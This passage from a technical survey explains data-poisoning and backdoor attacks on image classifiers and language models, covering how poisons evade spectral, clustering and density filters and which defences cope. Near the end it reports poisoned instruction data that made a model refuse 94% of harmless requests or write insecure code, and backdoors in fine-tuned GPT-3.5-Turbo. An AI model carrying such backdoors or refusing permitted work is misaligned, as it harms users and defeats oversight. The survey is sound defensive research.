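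The two-vote rule comes closest to handling poisons that outvote their nearest neighbours, but it also removes many clean images. On MNIST, it caught every poison and classified 83% of all points correctly, so the clean images it wrongly removed made up 17% of the dataset. Many of them were probably near the border between classes, where two votes can easily differ.

Combining the short-distance rule with an ordinary sparsity filter would remove both the rarest and the most typical data, but an attacker could still try to place poisons between those extremes.

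### Why not search for the best set of points to remove?

An alternative to fixed rules is to search for the set of removals that gives the best classifier. For an SVM, this might mean removing 20 of 1,000 points so that the margin between the classes is as wide as possible. There are about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose the 20 points, too many to try them all.

Ding, Yang and Huang, in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, even when one class is a single point. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

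The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dataset. Each variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of points on opposite sides of the origin. A flat boundary cannot put both points on the same side, so the solver must remove one from each pair, and the choice determines whether the variable is true or false. Other points represent the puzzle's conditions, and each is on the correct side with the required margin only if its condition holds. Anyone who could always find the best points to remove could therefore solve every such puzzle.

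Unless P = NP, the result also rules out any method that can get arbitrarily close to the best margin in time polynomial in both the size of the data and the precision required. Ding, Yang and Huang say this rules out an efficient approximation for any given precision, but their proof needs a precision that becomes finer as the puzzle grows. The proof therefore leaves open whether some efficient method always comes within, say, 1% of the best margin.

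The result also doesn't rule out defending an SVM, since it concerns the hardest datasets. The widest margin is only a proxy for the defender's goal, because the removals that produce it could include clean points near the boundary and leave poisons in place.

### What DBSCAN can still offer

Ding, Yang and Huang then applied DBSCAN, which groups points through chains of close neighbours, to each class separately and kept only the largest cluster. This removes both isolated points and small dense groups. It should also remove mislabelled points in the middle of another class, since these are far from the rest of the class they are labelled as.

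They prove that DBSCAN separates clean data from poisons perfectly if the clean members of each class form one connected region, every poison lies outside it by at least some distance δ, and there is enough clean data to fill the region without gaps. If Δ is the width of the region and ρ its intrinsic dimension, the number of clean points needed grows at least as fast as (Δ/δ)<sup>ρ</sup>. When δ is a tenth of Δ, this means 1,000 points in three dimensions and ten billion in ten, before constant factors. They consider the bound overly cautious, because a defence can work without removing every poison.

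The theorem's assumptions rule out much of the difficulty, because a poison placed among clean points with the same label violates the second condition. If a class has two natural groups, it violates the first condition, and the defender would discard the smaller group.

Ding, Yang and Huang tested DBSCAN and four of the five original filters against Koh and colleagues' strongest attack. The nearest-neighbour and loss filters had F1 scores below 10% for detecting the poisons. DBSCAN generally did better than the centre and slab filters, and its accuracy fell less as the share of poison rose. This suggests that many poisons that pass a k-distance filter are in small separate groups.

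This is less encouraging because DBSCAN's radius was adjusted until the number of points outside the largest cluster equalled the number of poisons, a number a real defender would not know. The three real datasets also had between 16 and 112 features, compared with 5,116 for Enron, where the attack had done so much harm. On artificial data, most of the defences became much less accurate as the intrinsic dimension increased, as we would expect if extra dimensions let the attacker place more harmful points at an ordinary distance.

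### What the filter costs the attacker

A filter could be worthwhile even if poisons get past it, provided that evading it makes them much weaker. Koh and colleagues found that this depends on the filter. Their attacks would have been no stronger without the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters.

The filters that limit position did weaken the attack. Without a limit on distance from the centre, a poison can distort a linear model as much as the attacker likes. The slab filter made the most difference on images. On a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, 1% poison raised the error from 0.7% to 4% when the attacker could ignore the slab filter, and hardly at all otherwise. On pictures of dogs and fish, the error was 8% without the filter and 5% with it. On Enron, the filter reduced the damage by only a few percentage points.

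Weak attacks account for some of the apparent drop in damage when poisons must evade detection. An earlier kind of attack, changed only to keep its poisons within the limits, could not raise the error on Enron above 10%. An improved version, with grouped poisons and a better search, raised it above 20%. An attack that did not plan for the loss filter reached 10% error against it, while one that planned for it reached 24%. Paudice and colleagues' trade-off between damage and detectability is real in some settings, but a test with a poorly adapted attack will exaggerate it.

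Evading the filters also took little computation. One of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error on Enron to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

When the attacker didn't expect the defender to stop training early, or assumed the wrong measure of error, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters.

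## Backdoor poisons mixed with clean data in the learned features

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on poisons being separated from clean images in the feature space of a network trained on poisoned data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Under this assumption, the target class splits into a clean group and a poisoned group, while every other class forms a single group. If the assumption fails, the poisons lie among clean images with the same label, and a defender who examines one class at a time may find nothing unusual.

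### When the attacker controls training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, broke the assumption by changing how the network trains. They added a second network, called a discriminator, which receives only an image's features and tries to tell whether the image carries the trigger. The classifier then minimises

*L* − λ*L*<sub>D</sub>,

where *L* is its own error, *L*<sub>D</sub> is the discriminator's error and λ sets the balance. The classifier therefore learns the backdoor while making the features of triggered and clean images as hard to tell apart as possible.

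The attacker added a trigger, a white square, to 5% of the training images and gave them all the same label. As a result, poisons made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on the GTSRB traffic signs.

To measure the overlap, Tan and Shokri split the target class into two groups with 2-means clustering and compared the groups with the true division into poisoned and clean images. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of images the clustering gets right, either by putting two of the same kind together or by separating two of different kinds. A random half-and-half split gets about half the pairs right, so the index subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result so that a perfect split scores 1 and a random one about 0.

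The table compares a network trained normally on the poisoned data with one trained by the attacker's method. "Success after filter" is the attack success rate after the defender removes the more heavily poisoned group and retrains.

| Data and network | Normal training: Rand index | Normal training: success after filter | Attacker's training: Rand index | Attacker's training: success after filter |
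|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.979 | 1.7% | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.998 | 1.9% | 0.001 | 96.2% |
| GTSRB, DenseNet | 0.997 | 0.0% | 0.271 | 91.4% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.997 | 1.1% | 0.642 | 74.3% |

The split in the last row was still much better than chance, but the data contained 1,844 poisons, so a filter can remove many of them and still leave enough to implant the backdoor.

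Spectral signatures did no better. On CIFAR-10 the filter removed about 46% of the target class, so random removal would have left about 54% of the poisons. It left 47% of them with one network and 63% with the other. After retraining, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time with both networks.

These results require an attacker who controls training, which is more than data poisoning allows. The poisons were ordinary patched images, and a defender who trained a network on the same dataset would get the results in the "normal training" columns, where both filters work almost perfectly. The poisons overlapped with clean data in the features of the attacker's network, not in the data itself, so the overlap is mainly a risk for a firm that accepts a finished network from someone else and uses its features to check the training set.

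### Overlap through the data alone

Qi and colleagues produced a similar overlap without changing the training process. Their attacker adds some triggered images with false labels, as usual, and others with their correct labels.

The correctly labelled images weaken the shift *a* that the trigger adds to the features, which is what normally separates the poisons from clean data. Suppose some cars with the trigger have the label "cat" and others keep the label "car". If *a* were large enough to turn the prediction for every triggered car into "cat", the network would misclassify the ones labelled "car". To fit both labels, the network has to combine the trigger with details of each image, so the shift stays smaller and the poisons' features keep more of their individual differences. Qi and colleagues also varied the trigger between training images, so that the poisons had less in common.

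Leaving the true labels on some triggered training images also weakens the backdoor. If half of them keep their true labels, a Bayes-optimal network would give triggered inputs the target label only about half the time. Qi and colleagues measured a 52.1% success rate when they used the same trigger in training and on the deployed model. They recovered much of the loss by using a weaker trigger in training. The mixture argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the poisons and the later triggered inputs come from the same distribution.

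Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are two versions of the attack, both tested on CIFAR-10. Every attack in the next table used 150 mislabelled poisons, or 0.3% of the training set. Adaptive-Blend also added 150 images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, and Adaptive-Patch added 300. SCAn is a filter that fits a two-group model to each class. SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, uses robust statistics.

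| | Blend | BadNets | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 89.0% | 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Poisons removed, spectral signatures | 53.8% | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poisons removed, activation clustering | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Poisons removed, SCAn | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Poisons removed, SPECTRE | 96.4% | 100.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
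| Attack success after SPECTRE | 5.7% | 0.8% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

The SPECTRE row is the most informative because SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisons from the six older attacks in the full comparison and almost none from the two new ones. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed every poison in the ordinary Blend attack, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend is weak evidence that the new method is harder to detect.

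The overlap also shows in the silhouette score, which compares each image's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. The score was 0.47 for BadNets, 0.26 for Blend, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch. If the ratio of the two distances were the same for every image, a score of 0.47 would mean that the other group was on average about 90% further from an image than its own group, and a score of 0.11 would mean about 12% further.

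The small number of poisons does not fully explain the result, because SPECTRE still removed 84% of ordinary Blend's poisons when there were only 50. SPECTRE removed fewer of Adaptive-Blend's poisons as correctly labelled images were added. Without these images, it removed 67.3% of the poisons and attack success fell to 9.1%. It removed 37.1% with 100 of the images and none of the poisons with 200 or more. But with 450, the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time even without a defence. NIST describes this trade-off between success and detectability, although an attacker can give up about 12 percentage points of success and keep most of the attack's effectiveness.

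The overlap also has limits. It weakened considerably once there were 1,000 mislabelled poisons, and the filters caught many more. With a VGG-16 network, spectral signatures removed 59% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 53% of the Adaptive-Patch ones. On GTSRB, the method removed 74% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons, but only by discarding a quarter of the clean data. Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean features when they used the true labels to fit the best flat boundary between them.

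None of the four filters measures local density, so the experiment doesn't directly test a filter that uses k-distance. It also doesn't contradict the theory that backdoors favour low clean density, because that theory concerns the distribution of the images themselves. Clean photographs with half a cartoon cat faintly printed over them are rare, whatever the network's features look like. The poisons can be in a sparse region of input space while the network places them among ordinary members of the target class.

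### Training that pulls the poisons out again

*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) uses the defender's control of training for the opposite purpose. Its Local-Feature-Powered Defense trains the network's features to reflect similarity in the images, where the trigger is still present.

For each image, the method finds ten corners, or points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction. It then counts how many of the small patches around these corners have a close match in another image. If two images match unusually well, an extra term in the training loss pulls their features together. Images of different things rarely share much detail unless they contain the same trigger. The correctly labelled triggered images therefore hinder the attack, because they draw the poisons away from the clean members of the target class.

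The next step is a density filter. For each class, the defender takes a clean validation set and computes its average features μ and their covariance Σ, which records how widely the features vary in each direction. The density at a training image *x* is then proportional to

exp(−½ (φ(*x*) − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (φ(*x*) − μ)),

and the filter flags images where it is low. This estimates clean density, since no poisons enter μ or Σ. Finally, the defender trains the network to forget the flagged images.

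On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% mislabelled poisons and an equal number of correctly labelled images with the trigger, the filter flagged essentially every poison from Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch and at most 0.2% of clean images. Attack success fell from 84.4% to 4.8% for Adaptive-Blend and from 66.1% to 6.3% for Adaptive-Patch, while accuracy fell by 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively.

Rival defences did badly in the same test, including the universal detector based on DBSCAN that Guo had earlier developed with Tondi and Barni. For both attacks, its best cut-off flagged nothing, so no cut-off beat random guessing. That detector treats isolated points as suspicious, so its failure is some evidence that the poisons were embedded among the clean points rather than scattered around the edge of the class.

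The near-perfect figures for LFPD depend on a cut-off that can't be chosen without knowing which images are poisons. Guo, Demontis and colleagues set each method's cut-off to give the largest gap between the share of poisons caught and the share of clean images flagged. They used one dataset and one network design. They also measured the attack's success with the weak trigger from training, and acknowledge that a stronger one would work better, so the 4.8% and 6.3% may understate what remains of the backdoor. A trigger with no sharp corners might produce few matches, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

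A later defence also steers training, by sending what the network learns from poisoned and clean images into separate branches. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests it against an attacker who makes poisoned features resemble clean ones. The defence cut attack success from 80.84% to 1.90%. But without the defence, the attack reduced clean accuracy to 75.58%, compared with 90.03% with it, so a victim might well have noticed the attack anyway. According to the paper, the defence worked because the attacker's extra training objective produced the resemblance, which did not carry over to a network trained without that objective. Tan and Shokri's attack has the same weakness.

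### Looking somewhere other than the last layer

Because poisoned and clean data may overlap in the final features, *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through all the layers of a trained network. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest image from the class that the network predicts. For a real truck, this rank should be low in almost every layer. If a trigger makes the network classify a cat as a truck, many other images may be nearer to the cat than any truck is in the early layers, even if the cat ends up among trucks in the last one.

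An earlier version of *TED-LaST* pooled the rank patterns of all classes, and triggered images often fell within the wide range of normal patterns. *TED-LaST* compares each input only with clean images of its predicted class, and gives more weight to layers that separate that class well from the others. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score was 93.7% for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 69.4% for the earlier version, and 92.9% for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 79.3%. On GTSRB, it scored 96.7% for Adaptive-Blend and 98.0% for Adaptive-Patch.

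The method needs 200 clean images per class, and Mo and colleagues set it to reject about 5% of clean inputs. Their test sets contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes the results look better than they would in normal use. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, the method would reject about 50 clean inputs for every triggered input it caught.

More importantly for density-aware sampling, the method checks inputs to a deployed model and does not clean the training set. The attacker's inputs to the deployed model carry the full trigger, while the training poisons carry a weaker one. A detector could therefore catch nearly all of those inputs and still miss the poisons that created the backdoor.

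The difference matters in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which does divide the training set. The defence uses CLIP, an outside model that the poisons could not have influenced, to assess the images. Against an attack that used Qi and colleagues' method of masking parts of the trigger, it caught most of the strongly triggered images but missed many weakly triggered ones. This test used a poisoning rate of 5%, about 17 times the rate of mislabelled poisons in Qi and colleagues' main experiments.

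Differences in poisoning rate may also explain a conflict between published results. *RPP* (2026) reports that spectral signatures caught 84% of the poisons from Adaptive-Blend and 86% from Adaptive-Patch, and that activation clustering caught 88% and 92%. The two filters also flagged between 7% and 9% of clean images. Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures caught only 13% and 10% of the poisons, and activation clustering none. Both results could be right if the attacker in *RPP* used many more poisons, because Qi and colleagues' attacks became easier to detect as the number grew. A claim to detect Adaptive-Blend therefore means little unless it includes the number of poisons.

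A defender can also test whether a trained model has a backdoor without looking for individual poisons. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) does this by trying to separate a backdoor's effect from the features that normally identify a class. It reports good results on Adaptive-Blend and on a new variant that uses the target class's own features in the trigger. A developer warned of a backdoor would know to stop using the model, but not which training images to remove.

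Of these approaches, LFPD has the best reported result for cleaning the training set at a low poisoning rate. It still needs an independent test with a cut-off chosen in advance.

### A hat as a trigger

Every defence so far looks for some difference between poisoned and clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that there need not be any difference unless the defender assumes something about clean data.

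"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any image as a cat if it contained a hat. Cats in hats are unusual, but a clean dataset might contain some. The network would have learned the same association if the same pictures had been real photographs collected without an attacker.

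A backdoor can also exist without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. These are natural counterparts of the repeated birthday cakes in CC3M.

They conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is an ill-defined task. Detection can still work, but every working defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume latent separability, while others assume that the trigger is small or that poisons do not improve accuracy on clean images. A clean-label attack can violate the last assumption because its images are still useful examples of their class.

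Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength by how much one more example changes the model. If *g*(*k*) is the average output on images with the feature when *k* training images contain it, the strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

This ties the assumption to the attack's success. A trigger that works must raise *g* from a low value to a high one, so *s* must be large somewhere in between. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and a defender would have as much reason to worry about it.

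To estimate feature strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks per experiment on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training image affected the results. They then searched for groups of images that strongly affected one another and removed the 10% of the dataset that appeared most often in these groups. In eight tests with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Another defence, which assumes poisons do not help with clean images, did better in six of the eight tests.

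The new assumption at first failed in one test. With 5% of the data poisoned, even a random half contained so many poisons that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The scores ranked poisons above clean images only 60.9% of the time. This rose to 99.3% when each network trained on a random 30% of the data, and the defence then removed 20% of the dataset for this test. Subsampling helps a density filter detect clustered poisons in much the same way, and in both cases the right sample size depends on the number of poisons.

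### Density as an assumption about clean data

Removing sparse points preserves clean data only if clean points are rarely sparse, which is doubtful for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many of the features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples, and a density filter is most likely to flag these examples.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 30 images of cats in hats. They could be family photographs, or an attacker could have submitted the same images as poisons. Their distances to every other image are the same in both cases, whether measured in pixel space, feature space or gradient space. Any rule that uses only the dataset must therefore treat both cases alike, so it will either discard the family photographs or keep the poisons.

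According to theory, backdoors work best where clean data are sparse. Even if every effective poison lay in such a region, though, most of the points there could still be clean. For example, when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, the density filter for CLIP discards about 1,000 clean pairs for every poison.

The tennis ball is a different problem, because the images from which the network learns to respond to it need not lie in sparse regions. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball pasted into the corner might lie far from any training image, but the network has learned its response from ordinary photographs of tennis balls, which have their own class in ImageNet. Removing sparse training points would leave those photographs in place.

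A trusted sample supplies information that the dataset alone doesn't contain, but it may be too small to show whether the cats in hats were planted. If all 30 are legitimate, a random trusted sample of 1,000 images from the same source would contain 0.6 of them on average, and about 55% of such samples would contain none. With none in the sample, the defender would estimate a low clean density around the hats whether or not anyone had planted them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the defender would need to check about 4,800 images by hand, nearly a tenth of the dataset.

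## What density-aware sampling removes, keeps and loses

After estimating a density for every training example, a defender needs a rule for using those estimates to sample a training set, and the choice of rule matters as much as the estimates. A rule that removes isolated poisons can make clustered poisons several times more common in training, and a rule that avoids sparse regions also discards rare clean examples.

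### Cut-offs and weighted draws

The simplest rule is a hard cut-off, which keeps every example whose estimated density is above a chosen value and drops the rest. A softer rule draws examples at random, with replacement, and lets density affect the odds. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated density at example *i*, each draw picks that example with probability

P(*i*) = *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>j</sub><sup>a</sup>,

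where the sum runs over the whole dataset and the defender chooses the exponent *a*. A positive exponent favours dense regions. At *a* = 1, an example with ten times the density comes up ten times as often. At *a* = 0, density has no effect and the draws are uniform. A negative exponent favours sparse regions, so at *a* = −1 an example with a tenth of the density comes up ten times as often.

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 common clean examples (density 1), 900 rare clean examples (density 0.1), and 100 poisons. The defender draws 5,000 examples. The table shows how many of them are poisons on average.

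| Placement of the poisons | Density at the poisons | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0 | *a* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.1 | 5.5 | 50 | 263 |
| Embedded | 1 | 54 | 50 | 28 |
| Clustered | 10 | 496 | 50 | 2.8 |

For isolated poisons and *a* = 1, the total weight is 9,000 for the common examples, 90 for the rare ones and 10 for the poisons. Poisons account for 10/9,100 of the draws, about a ninth of their share under uniform sampling. For clustered poisons, the same exponent raises their share of the training data from 1% to about 10%, and *a* = 2 would raise it to more than half.

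Only uniform sampling gives the same result for every placement of the poisons. An attacker who knows the exponent can look for a placement that the sampling favors, clustering the poisons if *a* is positive and isolating them if it is negative. The table uses observed densities, but a defender with a hand-checked sample could use clean density instead, and *a* = 1 would then work against clustered poisons too.

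A hard cut-off is less dangerous than weighted draws when the poisons are clustered. Dropping the sparsest 10% of this dataset removes all isolated poisons but keeps all clustered ones. The clustered poisons' share rises only from 1% to 1.1%, because the cut-off does not favour denser points among those it keeps. The defender can limit weighted draws in the same way by capping density at 1. At *a* = 1, this reduces the expected draws of clustered poisons from 496 to 54.

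With isolated poisons, raising *a* from 0 to 1 also reduces the draws of rare clean examples from 450 to about 49. The poisons and the rare clean examples have the same density, so there is one poison for every nine rare clean examples at any value of *a*. The exponent only changes how much of the sparse region enters the training set.

### Rules that favour sparse regions

Density-biased sampling began outside security, and its usual purpose was to keep sparse data. A uniform sample from a dataset with one huge cluster and several tiny ones may contain almost nothing from the tiny ones. Palmer and Faloutsos (2000), in *Density Biased Sampling*, addressed this by dividing the data into groups and sampling small groups more heavily. According to *Efficient techniques for mining spatial databases* (2012), their method takes each member of a group of size *n* with probability

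α / *n*<sup>e</sup>,

where α controls the size of the sample. A group then contributes α*n*<sup>1−e</sup> points on average. With *e* = 0, this is uniform sampling, and with *e* = 1 every group contributes equally. With *e* = ½, a group of 10,000 points contributes ten times as many as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times as many. If the groups cover regions of equal volume, *e* is simply −*a*.

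Palmer and Faloutsos also attach a weight of *n*<sup>e</sup>/α to each sampled point, so that the expected total weight of each group equals its original size. An analyst can use these weights to estimate properties of the whole dataset from a small sample, but using them in a poisoning defence would be a mistake. If a defender sampled with *a* = 1 and weighted each example's training error this way, each isolated poison drawn would count about nine times as much as under uniform sampling, so the 5.5 expected draws would have roughly the effect of the original 50.

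*Efficient biased sampling for approximate clustering and outlier detection* (Kollios, Gunopulos and colleagues, 2003) samples by local density to speed up both tasks on large datasets. *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) lists density-biased sampling among ways to thin out an overcrowded plot while preserving small clusters and isolated points. Keeping isolated points helps with finding outliers, but on a poisoned dataset it also keeps isolated poisons (263 expected draws at *a* = −1).

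Some methods for choosing training data have the same preference. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole. One way to choose it is to cover the data as widely as possible. The k-Center Greedy algorithm does this by repeatedly adding the example furthest from everything already chosen. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, warn that wide coverage makes the coreset more likely to contain poisons.

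How many poisons the sample contains depends on their placement. In the example with 20 poisons 100 units beyond the end of a line of 1,000 clean points, an algorithm that starts from the middle picks a poison as its second point. The other 19 poisons are then within 0.19 of a chosen point, so the algorithm takes all the clean points before it takes another poison. If the poisons had also been far from one another, the algorithm would have taken all of them early.

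### Weighted bagging

Bagging trains many models on different random resamples of a dataset and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned point can influence only the models whose resamples contain it. In 2011, *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* used a kernel density estimate to make outlying examples less likely to enter a resample. The researchers tested the method on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites. They described the results as preliminary but very promising.

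The vote can make a modest change in the odds of drawing a poison much more useful. Suppose each model trains on 100 draws from the dataset of 10,000. With uniform draws, about 37% of the models train on no poison. With *a* = 1 and isolated poisons, that rises to about 90%, so the unpoisoned models can easily outvote the others. But if the poisons are clustered, *a* = 1 leaves only about 0.003% of the models without a poison. The case for weighted bagging therefore depends on poisons being outliers in the density estimate, and tightly clustered poisons may not be.

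Later work on bagging went back to uniform sampling and provided a guarantee that holds wherever the poisoned points lie. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) argues that strong adaptive attacks often break defences supported only by experiments. Its ensemble returns the label that a model trained on a random resample is most likely to predict.

An example shows why this can lead to a proof. If an attacker replaces ten of 10,000 examples, a uniform resample of 100 contains at least one of them with probability 9.5%. All other resamples are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the attack can change any label's probability by at most 9.5 percentage points. A label that leads by 70% to 30% without the attack still wins with it. Nobody can train a model on every possible resample, so the 2020 method trains a limited number of models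 and estimates a lower bound for the leading label's probability and an upper bound for the runner-up's.

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this to the number of predictions an attacker could change at once. They derived an upper limit on how many poisons ordinary bagging can tolerate. They also replaced random draws with a fixed assignment based on hashing, which limits how many models each poison can reach.

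This kind of proof does not carry over directly to density-weighted sampling, because the attacker's data help determine the density estimates. Adding poisoned points can therefore change the probability of drawing every other example, including the clean ones. Training on small samples also usually lowers accuracy, for example when a model is trained on 100 examples instead of 10,000.

### Removing near-duplicates

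Near-duplicate removal limits how dense a cluster of poisons can be. Suppose it keeps only one example from any group less than 0.5 units apart. It would then keep one of the 20 poisons spaced 0.01 apart on a line, and all 1,000 clean points, because they are one unit apart. In CC3M, a similar rule would reduce the 798 nearly identical birthday cakes to one or a few.

But an attacker can space the poisons just beyond the limit. If the poisons were 0.6 units apart, all 20 would survive. With *k* = 5, their k-distance would be about 1.8, compared with 3 for a clean point, so a sparsity filter applied afterwards would still remove clean points before poisons. Raising the limit to one unit or more would force the poisons further apart but also start to remove clean points.

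This spacing made a large difference in experiments with a different kind of attack. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) studies systems in which a model looks up images and text in a database before answering a question. The attacker adds false entries to the database and leaves the training set unchanged. In one version of the attack, several entries contained exact copies of the same image. Removing images with identical hash values left only one copy, which greatly weakened the attack. In a clean-label version, the images differed slightly, and removing duplicates had no measurable effect. The hash only matches identical files, so a method that looks for approximate copies might have done better.

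A backdoor attacker may not want near-duplicates. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when an attacker can poison only a few images, the attack works well if those images come from different parts of feature space. This makes sense, since the attacker needs the network to connect the target label with the trigger and not with some other feature that the poisoned images share. Duplicate removal would find few similar images among them before the trigger is added, though training might still bring them closer together.

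The rule for handling duplicates can also let an attacker get clean data deleted. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes attackers who use their knowledge of how a developer removes duplicates to learn about the training set. If the rule deletes every copy, an attacker can make it delete an honest example by adding a copy with a wrong label. Approximate matching allows a subtler version, because several altered copies can each resemble the honest example more than they resemble one another. Keeping one copy from each group is safer if the developer can pick out the honest one.

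### Selecting for difficulty or quality

Many current selection methods do not estimate density at all. Zhao and Wressnegger choose examples by how uncertain a network is about them. They use entropy, which for an image *x* with predicted class probabilities *p*<sub>c</sub> is

*H*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub> log *p*<sub>c</sub>.

The entropy of a network's prediction over ten classes, using natural logarithms, is about 0.08 if the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, and 0.69 if it gives two classes 50% each. Networks tend to learn a backdoor quickly, so the entropy of their predictions on poisoned images falls early in training. Keeping only the images with the highest entropy should therefore leave out most poisons, wherever they lie in feature space.

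In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by Blend, coresets chosen by three measures of uncertainty generally contained less than 5% poison. But scores from a single epoch were unreliable, because late in training the network was certain about many clean images too. Zhao and Wressnegger rescale the entropy in each epoch and average it over many epochs. In the same test, this gave coresets with almost no poison. Averaging was not enough against some stealthier attacks, so their full method also trains the network to be less certain about examples that already have high entropy, which widens the gap between those examples and the poisons. They report that this stopped every backdoor they tested with little loss of accuracy.

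On clean data, this rule does roughly the opposite of a sparsity filter. It tends to keep rare images, because a network is usually less certain about them than about common ones. The rule assumes that the network learns poisons quickly. Images with randomly changed labels are often hard to learn, so the rule would probably keep many of them, which makes it better suited to backdoors than to indiscriminate attacks.

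Selection can also concentrate poisons if an attacker adapts to it. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied developers who fine-tune a language model on the best-scoring part of a pool of instructions and answers. Let *r* be the poisoning rate in the pool, *S*<sub>p</sub> the share of poisons that the selector keeps and *S*<sub>c</sub> the share of clean examples that it keeps. The poisoning rate among the selected examples is then *E* times the original rate, where

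*E* = *S*<sub>p</sub> / (*r* *S*<sub>p</sub> + (1 − *r*) *S*<sub>c</sub>).

The formula applies to any selection rule, including a density cut-off. In the worked example, the cut-off drops the sparsest 10%. If the poisons are clustered, *S*<sub>p</sub> is 1 and *S*<sub>c</sub> is about 0.9, so *E* is 1.11. The denominator is the share of the pool that the developer keeps, so *E* is highest when all the poisons pass and the developer keeps only a small part of the pool.

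The attacker in this study is a data supplier who can estimate how the selector will score a record and submits harmful records that score well. The next table shows the results for three selectors. IFD scores an example's difficulty, and DEITA and AlpaGasus score its quality.

| Selector | What the poisons teach | *E* | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | Refusing harmless requests | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
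| DEITA | Refusing harmless requests | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| DEITA | False facts | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.072 |
| AlpaGasus | False facts | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.003 |
| DEITA | Insecure code | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 56.7% |
| IFD | Insecure code | 0 | Not measured |

Without adaptation, the refusal poisons had an *E* of only 1.21 under IFD, so most of the concentration came from the attacker adapting to the selector. No selector was safe in general. DEITA diluted the refusal poisons slightly but concentrated the other two kinds, while IFD concentrated the refusal poisons but removed all the insecure code. Lowering the poisoning rate increased the concentration. At 1%, one attack reached an *E* of 10.78, so nearly 11% of the selected data was poison. This is close to what happens to clustered poisons under density-weighted draws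 with *a* = 1, although none of these selectors measures density.

Ren and colleagues' defence keeps only records that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. It also checks whether the selector accepts data from one supplier far more often than chance would explain. On a larger model, the defence reduced *E* from 6.67 to zero for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. A defender using density could similarly reject any example that looks sparse at either a small or a large *k*, which is close to Breunig and colleagues' advice to use each point's highest outlier score.

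### How much poison can remain

Removing some of the poisons stops an attack only if fewer remain than the attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that backdoors in language models need a near-constant number of poisons, not a fixed share of the training data, so a developer cannot stop them by collecting more clean data. In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on ordinary instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful questions containing a trigger with harmful answers. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

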